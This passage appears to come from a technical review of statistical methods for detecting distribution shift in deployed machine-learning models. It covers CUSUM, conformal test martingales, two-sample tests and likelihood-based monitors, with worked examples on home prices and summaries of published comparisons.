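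Many monitors test a sliding window instead of separate batches. If the window holds the last 50 homes, consecutive windows share 49 of them, so a window that passes the test is usually followed by another that passes. In simple experiments, Cobb and Van Looveren found false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the nominal level of each test. Such a detector is much less sensitive than its users intended, and they don't know its real false-alarm rate. With a single threshold, the false-alarm probability also varies from one time step to the next.

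The analyst evaluates the whole monitor instead of each test. They run it on long streams drawn from reference data and record how many observations pass before the first false alarm. The mean of these counts is the average run length. Detection delay, the number of observations between a shift and the alarm, measures how quickly the monitor responds.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum algorithm, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, has no fixed window. It needs a density q for the shifted inputs as well as the density p of the training inputs. Each new input contributes the log-likelihood ratio

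ℓ(x) = log q(x) − log p(x),

which is positive when the input is more probable after the shift than before it. The algorithm keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and takes three steps for every input:

1. Add ℓ(x) to S.
2. If S is now negative, reset it to zero.
3. If S has reached the threshold h, raise an alarm.

For a shift from N(0,1) to N(2,1), the contribution is 2x − 2, which averages −2 before the shift and +2 after it. In the table, the threshold is 7 and the market shifts after the fourth home.

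| Home | x | Contribution 2x − 2 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fourth shifted home, close to the average delay for this threshold. The reset keeps the delay short. Without it, the total would have been −6 when the market shifted, or about −2,000 if a thousand unshifted homes had come first.

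A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e^h observations before a false alarm, which is about 1,100 for h = 7. This guarantee goes back to the sequential test that Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, which adds up log-likelihood ratios from a fixed starting point and stops when the total leaves a chosen interval (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*). If nothing has changed, the total from any one starting point has a probability of at most e^−h of ever reaching h. CUSUM amounts to starting a new Wald test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them reaches h (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*). On average, then, at least e^h tests have to start before one of them gives a false alarm. The bound is cautious, and the actual average in this example is about 5,300 observations.

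Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no procedure does much better. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, he considered all procedures with an average run length of at least γ and compared their average delays in the worst case. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

log γ / KL(q‖p),

and CUSUM with h = log γ achieves it. In the example this gives 7/2 = 3.5 homes. The real average is slightly higher, mainly because the total usually overshoots the threshold. Since the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, doubling the time between false alarms costs only 0.35 homes.

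Lorden's criterion measures the worst-case delay over both the time of the shift and the data before it. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) also covers the average delay for a shift that comes after many false alarms and restarts, which may be closer to what the operator of a long-running monitor experiences. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the evidence from all possible starting points, while CUSUM uses only the starting point with the strongest evidence.

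#### When the new distribution is unknown

A CUSUM has to be designed for a particular q, but nobody knows q in advance. A CUSUM designed for N(2,1) would take roughly 450 homes to detect the shift to N(0.8, 0.36), because the average contribution after that shift is −0.4. One designed for the actual shift would take about 14. The contraction to N(0, 0.25) would practically never trigger the CUSUM designed for N(2,1).

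An analyst can instead accumulate falls in log p(x) itself. Each home adds the reference average minus its own log-density, minus an allowance of, say, 0.5 nats so that the total tends to drift down when nothing has changed. In the running example, a threshold of 8.8 gives the same guarantee of 1,100 observations. The delay after the shift to N(2,1) rises from 4 homes to about 7, but the monitor detects a shift to N(−2,1) just as quickly. The rule still implicitly assumes a new distribution, because it is equivalent to a CUSUM for a shift to N(0, 4.9), and so it responds to more extreme home sizes in both directions.

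A third option is to estimate q from the incoming data. For each possible shift time, the generalized likelihood ratio uses the member of a family of distributions that best fits the data since then. This adapts to the shift but takes more computation, and the threshold has to allow for the estimate fitting noise.

### Moving averages and unnormalized densities

Moving averages do not need q either. A plain one averages the last w log-likelihoods. An exponentially weighted one updates

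A_t = (1 − λ) A_{t−1} + λ log p(x_t),

so that the influence of old values fades gradually. With λ = 0.1, it varies about as much as a plain average of 19 observations.

The window length determines which shifts the chart detects quickly. Suppose the alarm limit is four standard errors below the reference average. With a window of 50 homes, the limit is 0.4 nats below that average, and each home from N(2,1) lowers the windowed average by about 0.04 nats, so the alarm takes about 10 homes. With a window of 5, it takes about 4 homes. But a small shift that lowers the mean log-density by 0.3 nats moves the 50-home average by three standard errors and the 5-home average by only about one, so the short window will probably miss it for a long time. Running two or three windows together covers both cases if the analyst sets the limits on reference streams with all of them running. Short windows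 need particular care because the long lower tail of the log-densities affects them most.

Some neural density models cause a different problem. They supply only an unnormalized density, which is the true density multiplied by an unknown constant. A moving average can tolerate this, since the constant shifts every value equally. CUSUM can't, because the unknown constants of p and q add a spurious drift to every contribution. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) therefore replaces the log-density with the Hyvärinen score,

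½ ‖∇ log p(x)‖² + Δ log p(x),

where ∇ is the gradient and Δ the sum of the second derivatives. Both remove the constant. The contribution of each input is its score under p minus its score under q, times a multiplier that the analyst chooses. For the shift from N(0,1) to N(2,1), with a multiplier of 1, this is again 2x − 2, so nothing is lost. When the spread changes as well, the two versions differ. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) instead estimates the normalizing constants, which can bring performance close to that of ordinary CUSUM.

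### Testing by betting

CUSUM makes false alarms rare, but one will come eventually. Betting methods limit the probability that one ever comes.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the data have shifted. Before each observation, the gambler chooses a function b that gives the factor by which each possible outcome would multiply the wealth:

M_t = M_{t−1} × b_t(x_t), with M_0 = 1.

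A bet is fair if b can't be negative and averages 1 when there has been no shift. The gambler may use all past data to choose the bet, but not the observation about to arrive.

By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units. If the gambler could reach 20 units with a probability above 1/20, stopping there would give an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often people check it.

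When p and q are known, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is a fair bet because its average under p is the integral of q, which is 1. The gambler's wealth is then the exponential of the CUSUM total without the resets. For the eight homes in the table, it falls to e^−6, or 0.0025, by the time of the shift, then recovers to e^1.8, or about 6, which is not enough for an alarm. CUSUM's reset restores a losing gambler's wealth to one unit, which is why CUSUM detects shifts quickly but can't bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

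### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale (a martingale is a gambler's wealth over time in a fair game) doesn't require p to be known exactly. It converts each new log-likelihood into a rank r, the fraction of all log-likelihoods so far that are lower, with ties broken at random. If all the data come from one distribution, these ranks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution is and however poor the density model. A poor model makes shifts harder to detect but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

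A fair bet is now any non-negative function of r that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the resulting test, in which the monitor computes the rank, multiplies the wealth by the bet and stops if the wealth has reached 1/α. The next table applies two such bets, 1.5 − r and 0.5/√r, to the earlier homes and one more. Both bets increase the wealth when the rank is low, meaning the density is unusually low. To keep the arithmetic simple, the ranks are relative to a very large set of unshifted homes.

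| Home | x | Rank r | 1.5 − r | Wealth | 0.5/√r | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.764 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.424 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.162 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.920 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.009 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.271 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 1.42 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.021 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 3.41 | 4.84 |
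| 8 | 1.9 | 0.057 | 1.44 | 2.40 | 2.09 | 10.1 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 0.005 | 1.49 | 3.59 | 7.00 | 70.6 |

The second bet passes 20 at the fifth shifted home. The first gains at most 50% per home and would need about six more homes to pass 20. But the second bet would do worse than the first after a shift that lowered the ranks only slightly.

In practice, an algorithm learns the bet as the data arrive. A common form is 1 + η(r − ½), where r is the rank and η is positive for a bet on high ranks and negative for a bet on low ones. Because η can take either sign, this bet can detect the contraction to N(0, 0.25), which raises the average rank from 0.5 to 0.70. The shift to N(0.8, 0.36) remains difficult to detect because its average rank, 0.45, is close to 0.5.

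Ranking homes by log p(x) loses some information, because a home two standard deviations above average gets the same rank as one two below. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the likelihood ratio of new to old data is the score that loses no information. For the shift to N(2,1), log p(x) retains about 1.37 of the 2 nats of divergence, so even the best test based on it would take about one and a half times as long to detect the shift as the best test based on the likelihood ratio.

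#### Test-time contamination

The method becomes less sensitive after a shift, because each new home joins the pool of earlier values and makes later ones look less unusual. In the running example, a home from N(2,1) has an average rank of 0.14 among unshifted homes. Once half the pool is shifted homes, the average rank of the next one is 0.32, and it keeps moving towards 0.5. If the wealth hasn't reached 20 by then, it may never do so.

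Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. They show the average rank drifting back towards 0.5 after a simulated shift at the 300th observation. The problem is worst when the shift comes early. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* ran 50 conformal martingales on streams that had shifted from the start. With no earlier data for comparison, the ranks were perfectly uniform, so there was nothing to detect. When the shift came a little later, many of the 50 still missed it.

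### Comparing with a fixed reference set

The natural solution, ranking every new log-likelihood against a fixed held-out reference set, makes the bets unfair. Suppose that, by chance, the 100 reference homes are slightly more typical than the market as a whole. New homes will then rank a little below 0.5 on average for as long as the monitor runs, and an algorithm that learns to bet on low ranks will accumulate large winnings without any shift.

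Shaer and colleagues correct this with a penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rank of any value in a reference set of n differs from its rank in the full distribution by no more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For δ = 0.1, ε is 0.12 with 100 reference values and 0.039 with 1,000. The bet becomes

b = 1 + κ[η(r − ½) − |η|ε], where κ = 1/(½ + ε) keeps it from going negative.

Liu and colleagues compare the penalty to a tax because it applies to every bet, in proportion to the stake, whatever the outcome. With 1,000 reference homes and a full bet on low ranks (η = −1), home 5 in the table multiplies the wealth by 1.84, compared with 1.98 without the penalty.

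The drawback is that a shift is detectable only if it moves the average rank by more than ε. Shaer and colleagues tested the method on 15 kinds of damage to photographs, ranking each photograph by how uncertain an image classifier was about it. The method detected the damage faster than the standard martingale when it had 500 or more reference images, but not when it had 100. They name the likelihood of the inputs as another possible score, and the test needs only its rank.

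The 5% limit on the false-alarm rate applies only if the bound ε holds for the reference set. Allowing for reference sets where it fails, the guaranteed limit is 14.5% with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the method's actual false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Cai and colleagues, whose braking system estimates distances from camera images, also used a fixed calibration set, but without a penalty. They generated ten reconstructions of each image, ranked their errors against 3,980 calibration images, and combined the ranks into a martingale. They then subtracted an allowance of 4 from its logarithm and fed the result into a CUSUM with a threshold of 40. The detector caught the shift in all 50 simulated drives through heavier rain than in training, and raised 3 false alarms in 50 ordinary drives. A version without the relevance weights described earlier also caught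 every shift and raised no false alarms. These are good results, but the paper states no error rate for the thresholds, and zero false alarms in 50 drives is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

#### The cost of waiting

A gambler who bets throughout a long period without a shift keeps losing log-wealth on average. In the running example with 1,000 reference homes, a constant bet on low ranks that ran through 4,000 unshifted homes would need at least about 490 shifted ones to recover its expected losses. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by setting small bets to zero, but the cut-off needs tuning, and a high one slows the response to a shift.

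Liu and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that removes the tuning. It divides the initial unit of wealth among an endless series of gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds its share in cash until its starting time, then spreads it over all constant bets. The gambler that starts just after the shift has lost nothing by then, and its successful bets come to make up most of its wealth. The total wealth is still that of a single gambler who started with one unit, so Ville's inequality still applies.

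Gamblers that start later must have smaller shares. The one that starts after 4,000 observations gets about 2.5 millionths of a unit and has to multiply it eight million times to reach 20. But its wealth can grow exponentially, and a factor of eight million is only 15.9 nats. In the running example, the best constant bet would gain roughly 0.4 nats per shifted home, so reaching 20 would take about 40 homes, plus some for finding the right bet. The delay grows with the logarithm of the shift time, because the shares shrink only slightly faster than the reciprocal of the starting time.

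The experiments agree with this calculation. In simulations where the scores shifted from N(0,1) to N(1,1), the method by Shaer and colleagues had a median delay of 24 observations for an immediate shift and 216 for one after 4,000 normal observations. For shifts after 4,000 normal observations, the new method was 2.0 to 4.2 times faster across the simulated shifts. On damaged photographs after 8,000 normal ones, it was 3.4 to 5.3 times faster. With 1,000 reference images, it took 51 images instead of 245. The methods were about equally fast for immediate shifts in the simulations, so the advantage comes from long periods before a shift, which most deployed models have. However, the new method's computation grows slightly faster than the square of the stream's length. Its theory covers only a shift to one fixed new distribution, although the simulations included gradual drift.

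#### An exact alternative to the penalty

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by calculating exactly how ranks against a fixed reference set depend on one another. With n reference values there are n + 1 gaps for a new value to fall into. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next value falls into gap j is

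(1 + number of earlier new values in gap j) / (n + t),

where t is the position of the next value in the stream. With three reference homes, the first new home falls into each of the four gaps with probability 1/4. If it falls into the lowest gap, the second does so with probability 2/5 and into each of the others with probability 1/5. A bet that is fair under these probabilities needs no safety margin, and the 5% limit holds without a separate allowance for bad reference sets.

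In simulations, a version that bets on the average rank reached an 80% detection rate sooner than Shaer and colleagues' method in every setting from their own experiments. Another version bets on whether ranks cluster near the middle or near both ends, which leaves their average unchanged. Ranks of log p(x) might cluster near both ends if a market came to consist of very ordinary and very unusual homes, with few in between.

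Under the formula, as new values accumulate in certain gaps, the method assigns higher probability to those gaps, so each further value there provides less evidence. Kuang and Xia prove that for a given size of reference set, no method with this guarantee can exceed a certain power, whatever the distribution. Only a larger reference set can raise that limit.

### Which guarantee, and at what cost in delay?

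A monitor can guarantee a long average time to a false alarm, as CUSUM does, or a small probability of ever raising one, as betting methods do. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that the two guarantees are mutually exclusive. If the average time to a false alarm is finite, one is certain to occur eventually.

A long average run length also doesn't rule out early false alarms. A monitor that raises one at the first home half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 homes, has an average run length of about 10,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also guarantee that, in their version, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, this bound is 1% for the first 100 homes.

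Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes the detection delay depend on when the shift happens, because a monitor that runs indefinitely must become harder to trigger as time passes. Liu and colleagues prove that a delay growing with the logarithm of the shift time is unavoidable, even when p and q are known. The table gives the leading term of the delay for the shift to N(2,1) with both densities known.

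| Guarantee | Shift after 100 homes | After 4,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,100 homes on average before a false alarm | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | 3.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 |

The comparison makes CUSUM look better than it should, because CUSUM would raise nearly 200 false alarms in a million unshifted homes. Setting γ to 20 million would limit the expected number to about 0.05, and the delay would then also be 8.4. The two guarantees therefore lead to about the same delay when they provide the same protection over a known period.

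Older conformal methods have much longer delays than these. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can grow in proportion to the time at which the shift occurs, or with the square root of γ in the versions that control the average run length. In one simulation, their own method, which also restarts at every observation, detected the latest shifts about 350 times faster.

The choice depends mainly on what an alarm triggers. If an analyst only has to look at some charts, an occasional false alarm does little harm, and the team can set γ based on its workload. At 100 homes a day, a team that wants a guaranteed average of a year between false alarms would set γ to 36,500 and the CUSUM threshold to 10.5. If an alarm takes the model out of service or starts an expensive retraining, a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is easier to defend. *Retrain or not retrain* proposes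 conformal martingales for deciding whether to retrain. The limit covers only one run of the monitor, so a team that restarts it after each alarm accepts another 5% risk every time.

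## How does likelihood compare with other ways of detecting a shift?

Likelihood can score a single new observation, which most shift tests can't, but it often needs far more data than those tests to detect a modest change in the average input. According to Cobb and Van Looveren, most shift detectors select a window of recent data, summarize each observation, compute a test statistic and compare it with a threshold. A likelihood monitor summarizes each observation as log p(x), and the later steps can't recover any information that this number leaves out.

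### What one number leaves out

In the running example, log p(x) = −0.919 − ½x². Suppose every home becomes 0.3 standard deviations larger. Large homes move further from the old average, which lowers their density, but small homes move closer to it, which raises theirs. The two effects nearly cancel, and the mean log-density falls by only ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 nats. The standard deviation of log p(x) on reference data is 0.707, so the fall equals three standard errors when

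0.045 = 3 × 0.707 / √n, which gives n ≈ 2,200.

The average floor area moves by 0.3, and its standard deviation is 1, so a direct test of the average needs

0.3 = 3 × 1 / √n, which gives n = 100.

(At these sample sizes, each test would detect the shift about half the time.)

When the spread changes instead of the average, log-likelihood detects the shift better than a test of the average does. If the variance of floor area doubles and the average stays the same, the mean log-density falls by 0.5 nats, which is three standard errors for a sample of 18 homes. A test of the average can't detect this change.

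Having many inputs makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has 100 independent standard normal features and one of them shifts by 2. The mean log-density falls by 2 nats, but all 100 features contribute to its scatter, so its standard deviation is √(100/2) = 7.07. The fall equals three standard errors when

2 = 3 × 7.07 / √n, which gives n ≈ 113.

The log-density of the shifted feature alone has a standard deviation of 0.707, so 2 observations are enough to detect the shift. Nobody knows in advance which feature will shift, but testing the averages of all 100 features would still take only 5 observations, even with the threshold raised from 3 to 4.2 standard errors to allow for the number of tests.

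Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, call this effect detectability loss. They prove that for normal data and a shift of fixed size, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the log-likelihood shrinks at least in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of features. This happens even when the density is known exactly, so a better density model can't prevent it. They also looked for the effect in wine and particle-collision data, comparing windows of 500 observations before and after a shift. With about 10 features, the tests detected the shift little more than half as often as with one feature.

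This result applies only if the size of the shift stays fixed. If all 100 features shift by 2, the mean log-density falls by 200 nats, and a single observation is enough to detect the shift.

### Tests that compare two samples

Two-sample tests check whether a batch of new inputs could have come from the same distribution as a set of reference inputs. They require a batch of new inputs but no density model.

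The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test examines one feature at a time. It compares the fraction of reference values at or below z with the same fraction of new values, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two over all z. With a very large reference set and n new observations, a gap above 1.36/√n is significant at the 5% level. When there are several features, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by their number, so with 100 features each test uses 0.05%. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test instead when changes in rare values matter, because it is more sensitive in the tails. Neither test can detect the faulty database join described earlier, because each column keeps its distribution.

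Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features jointly. It uses a kernel k that measures how similar two inputs are, typically one that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are reference inputs and u and u′ are new ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(u, u′) − 2 × average k(x, u).

If the distributions are the same, old and new inputs are as similar to each other as they are among themselves, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original. Analysts often set the kernel's width to the median distance between the pooled inputs.

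MMD can detect the shift to N(0.8, 0.36), which leaves the mean log-density unchanged. With the kernel exp(−(x − u)²/2), the average similarity is 0.577 among old homes, 0.762 among new ones and 0.568 between the two groups, so MMD² is 0.20. For batches of 50 unshifted homes and a very large reference set, the standard deviation of MMD² is about 0.008.

The reference set is usually much larger than the new batch. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) finds that using the whole reference set detects more shifts than cutting it to the size of the batch.

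A classifier two-sample test turns the problem into prediction:

1. Label equal numbers of reference and new inputs "old" and "new".
2. Train a classifier on half of each group to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is too far above 50% to be chance, using a binomial test.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier and shuffles the labels to get the p-value. The classifier also estimates the density ratio w(x), which is approximately c/(1 − c) for an input that the classifier gives a probability c of being new. An analyst can use this estimate to find the new inputs that are least like the old ones. The main drawback is that inputs used to train the classifier can't also be used in the test, which leaves less data for detecting a shift.

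The next table applies the three-standard-error criterion to the running example, or the equivalent false-alarm rate of 0.27% for the KS test. The reference set is very large except in the last row, which is for the best possible classifier with equal numbers of old and new homes.

| Test | New homes needed if the average rises by 0.3 | New homes needed if the variance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-density | 2,200 | 18 |
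| Average floor area | 100 | cannot detect it |
| KS test | about 230 | about 480 |
| Classifier | about 630 | about 330 |

The KS test and the classifier are never the best methods here, but each detects both shifts reasonably well. The mean log-density detects one shift extremely well and the other very poorly.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. The analyst trains it on familiar data and uses the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction as the score. As with likelihood, the analyst can score a single observation and set a threshold using held-out data. The autoencoder's score doesn't require a density that integrates to one.

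An autoencoder's reconstruction error measures only how far an input lies from the pattern the network learned. Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses floor area and room count, which have a correlation of 0.9, to a single number representing overall size. A home ten standard deviations above average on both has a reconstruction error of zero because it lies on the learned line. Its log-density under a Gaussian model is about 53 nats below the peak, so a likelihood check would detect it.

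*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared a normalizing flow, which computes likelihood, with an autoencoder on records from two intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Each model was trained on one database and used to detect patients from the other. When trained on eICU, the flow had an AUROC of 1.00 and the autoencoder 0.97. When trained on MIMIC-IV, the flow had 0.87 and the autoencoder 1.00.

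The third result is stronger evidence against likelihood. When the familiar patients were those first admitted to a cardiovascular unit and the unfamiliar ones came from other units, the flow's AUROC was 0.32, compared with 0.79 for the autoencoder. The flow usually gave the unfamiliar patients a *higher* density, as density models often do with unfamiliar images. These tables are unusual, though, because the researchers summarized each patient's measurements over time with six statistics in each of seven overlapping windows, which turns one vital sign into 42 closely related columns. That would fit Kim and colleagues' explanation that strong correlation makes likelihood less reliable.

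### *Failing Loudly*

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of two-sample tests for deployed models. It simulated ten kinds of shift in two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. Most shifts came in versions that affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the new images. Each method compared held-out images from the original data with between 10 and 10,000 new ones at the 5% significance level, and the paper reports averages over five random splits.

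| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on a classifier's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The figures are the percentage of simulated shifts that each method detected. The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because its computation grows with the square of the sample size. To their surprise, separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, even with the heavy correction for multiple tests. The classifier trained to tell old data from new did poorly with small batches, as expected, because it uses half its data for training.

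The best method reused the class probabilities from an existing image classifier. For regression, the natural equivalent is a KS test on the model's predictions, which takes very little compute. But this test, like tests on the network features discussed earlier, can't detect a shift in anything the model doesn't use. For example, a price model that doesn't use the age of a home gives the same predictions when much older homes come on the market.

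Shifts that affected only a small fraction of the data were hard to detect. When 10% of the images had changed, the best method detected 54% of the shifts with 1,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for individual outliers may suit such cases better. Their comparison didn't include a density model, so it doesn't show how well likelihood would have done.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main numbers by repeating the experiments with three of the methods. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

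### Monitoring tools on aerial images

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) evaluated monitoring software that engineers can install today. They trained networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection, then tested the networks on photographs from two others. The accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, fell from 98% to 84% on the harder collection. The monitoring software analyzed the network's internal features.

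Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, ran two-sample tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs. Detection generally improved with larger windows. The Cramér-von Mises test, which is like the KS test but adds up the gaps between the cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest, did well even with 16 photographs. A test based on the Hellinger distance detected few shifts until the windows were larger. The detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a test that raised too many false alarms would also score well.

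The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, scored individual photographs:

| Score for one photograph | AUROC | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 3.7 ms |
| Other five methods | 0.713–0.732 | 0.1–1.0 ms |

The Mahalanobis distance, which is equivalent to a Gaussian log-density, was the most accurate of the six methods and the slowest. At a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted photographs, every method also flagged at least 83% of the unshifted ones, so none could reliably tell whether a single photograph was shifted.

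Almansour and Tonguz measured only computing time, because the time needed to fill a window depends on the application. A drone that takes one photograph per second needs between 16 and 64 seconds to fill the window, which is likely to matter much more than a few milliseconds of computation. They conclude that window tests detect shifts better but single-photograph scores respond faster.

I think this contrast comes partly from the design, because a monitor can also average single-photograph scores. If the Mahalanobis scores were independent and normal with equal variances, averaging 16 of them would raise the AUROC from 0.773 for one photograph to about 0.999. The same density model could then flag an extreme photograph immediately and a general shift after 16 seconds.

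### Comparisons on tables and regression models

Few recent comparisons on tabular or regression data include a likelihood detector, and those that do mostly score individual anomalies. One is the 47-table comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which a flow's likelihood came first. Another, in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja, 2026), tested 26 methods on a similar set of tables. When the methods learned from clean data, three of the top four used a density estimate. A simple Gaussian mixture came fourth, with an average AUROC of 0.879, close behind the winner's 0.892.

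In the same study, the mixture's AUROC dropped to 0.659 when the training data also contained some unlabelled anomalies, because the mixture fitted the anomalies as well. A flow was less affected, with its AUROC falling from 0.847 to 0.773. A team that fits its density model to last year's data should therefore check those data for errors first, particularly if it uses a Gaussian mixture.

The large comparisons on batches and streams don't include likelihood. Pullu and colleagues tested five two-sample methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial outcome to about 10 real columns and changed how it depended on them, then compared successive blocks of rows with a fixed reference sample. This was not a covariate shift, and the tests used the outcome as well as the inputs. A fast approximation of MMD worked best. It replaces each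 row with 200 random cosine features and compares their averages, so computation grows linearly with the number of rows. For the stronger changes, it flagged 80% of changed blocks and 3% of unchanged ones, taking about 3 seconds for a block of 2.75 million rows. It couldn't reliably detect changes that altered fewer than 0.6% of outcomes.

KS tests on each column flagged every block, whether or not it had changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns resembling identification numbers, whose values differed completely between the reference sample and every later sample. A density model fitted to those columns would probably have failed for the same reason.

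*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) reports results for 14 detectors, none of which uses a density model. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting demand for cloud computing, three established detectors that monitor prediction errors did not trigger in any of four drift scenarios. The paper attributes this to their being designed for classification, where each prediction is either right or wrong. A threshold on the absolute error, set on validation data, did trigger. A predictive score would have been an obvious addition because it also works with errors of any size.

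### When is likelihood the better choice?

Likelihood is the better choice when someone has to act on each observation as it arrives. A lender that wants to send unusual applications to a human reviewer, for example, can't wait for a batch of 50. Likelihood also suits shifts that severely affect only a few observations. Suppose a data-entry error puts one home's floor area eight standard deviations above average in a batch of 100. The batch's mean log-density falls by 4.5 standard errors, while its average floor area rises by only 0.8 standard errors. The home can be identified by its own log-density of −33.

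Likelihood is also good at detecting broken relations between inputs, provided the density model represents those relations. The faulty database join lowers the log-density by 4.3 nats per home, which is more than four of its standard deviations, so a handful of homes should reveal the fault. Likelihood has a practical advantage when privacy rules prevent a team from keeping old records. The team can delete the reference records once it has fitted the density model and stored the records' log-densities, whereas MMD and a classifier need the records for every new comparison.

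KS tests are simpler and usually much more sensitive than the log-likelihood when data arrive in batches and the likely shift is a moderate change in the average of one or two features, especially if the model has dozens of features. MMD or a classifier is safer when the inputs might become less varied, or when the kind of shift is unknown and a few hundred new observations are available. Raw images also need one of these two methods, preferably applied to features from a pretrained network.

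If they examine only the inputs, none of these methods can distinguish a change in variables that matter for the prediction from a change in variables that don't, as *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out.

A regression team could use both methods, scoring every row with a density model as it arrives and running KS tests on each day's batch, with each method allowed half of the team's acceptable false-alarm rate. In the example with 100 features, halving the rate raises the threshold for the feature averages from about 4.2 to 4.4 standard errors, and 5 observations are still enough to detect the shift.

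## How can slow drift, seasons and correlated data be handled?

The most effective approach is to condition the density model on the season and recent values, so that the log-likelihood falls only when an observation is unlikely given the time of year and the values just before it. The analyst also has to set thresholds on data in their original order and keep at least one reference set fixed, or slow drift will go unnoticed.

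Most alarm rules assume that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because this makes false-alarm rates easy to calculate. Betting methods need only a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the data is equally probable. Electricity demand, weather and sensor readings violate both conditions even when nothing is wrong, since today's temperature resembles yesterday's and every summer is warmer than the winter before it. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) gives river flow, air quality and telecommunications equipment as further examples, and warns that methods designed for independent data produce more false alarms or longer delays on such streams.

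### How correlation multiplies false alarms

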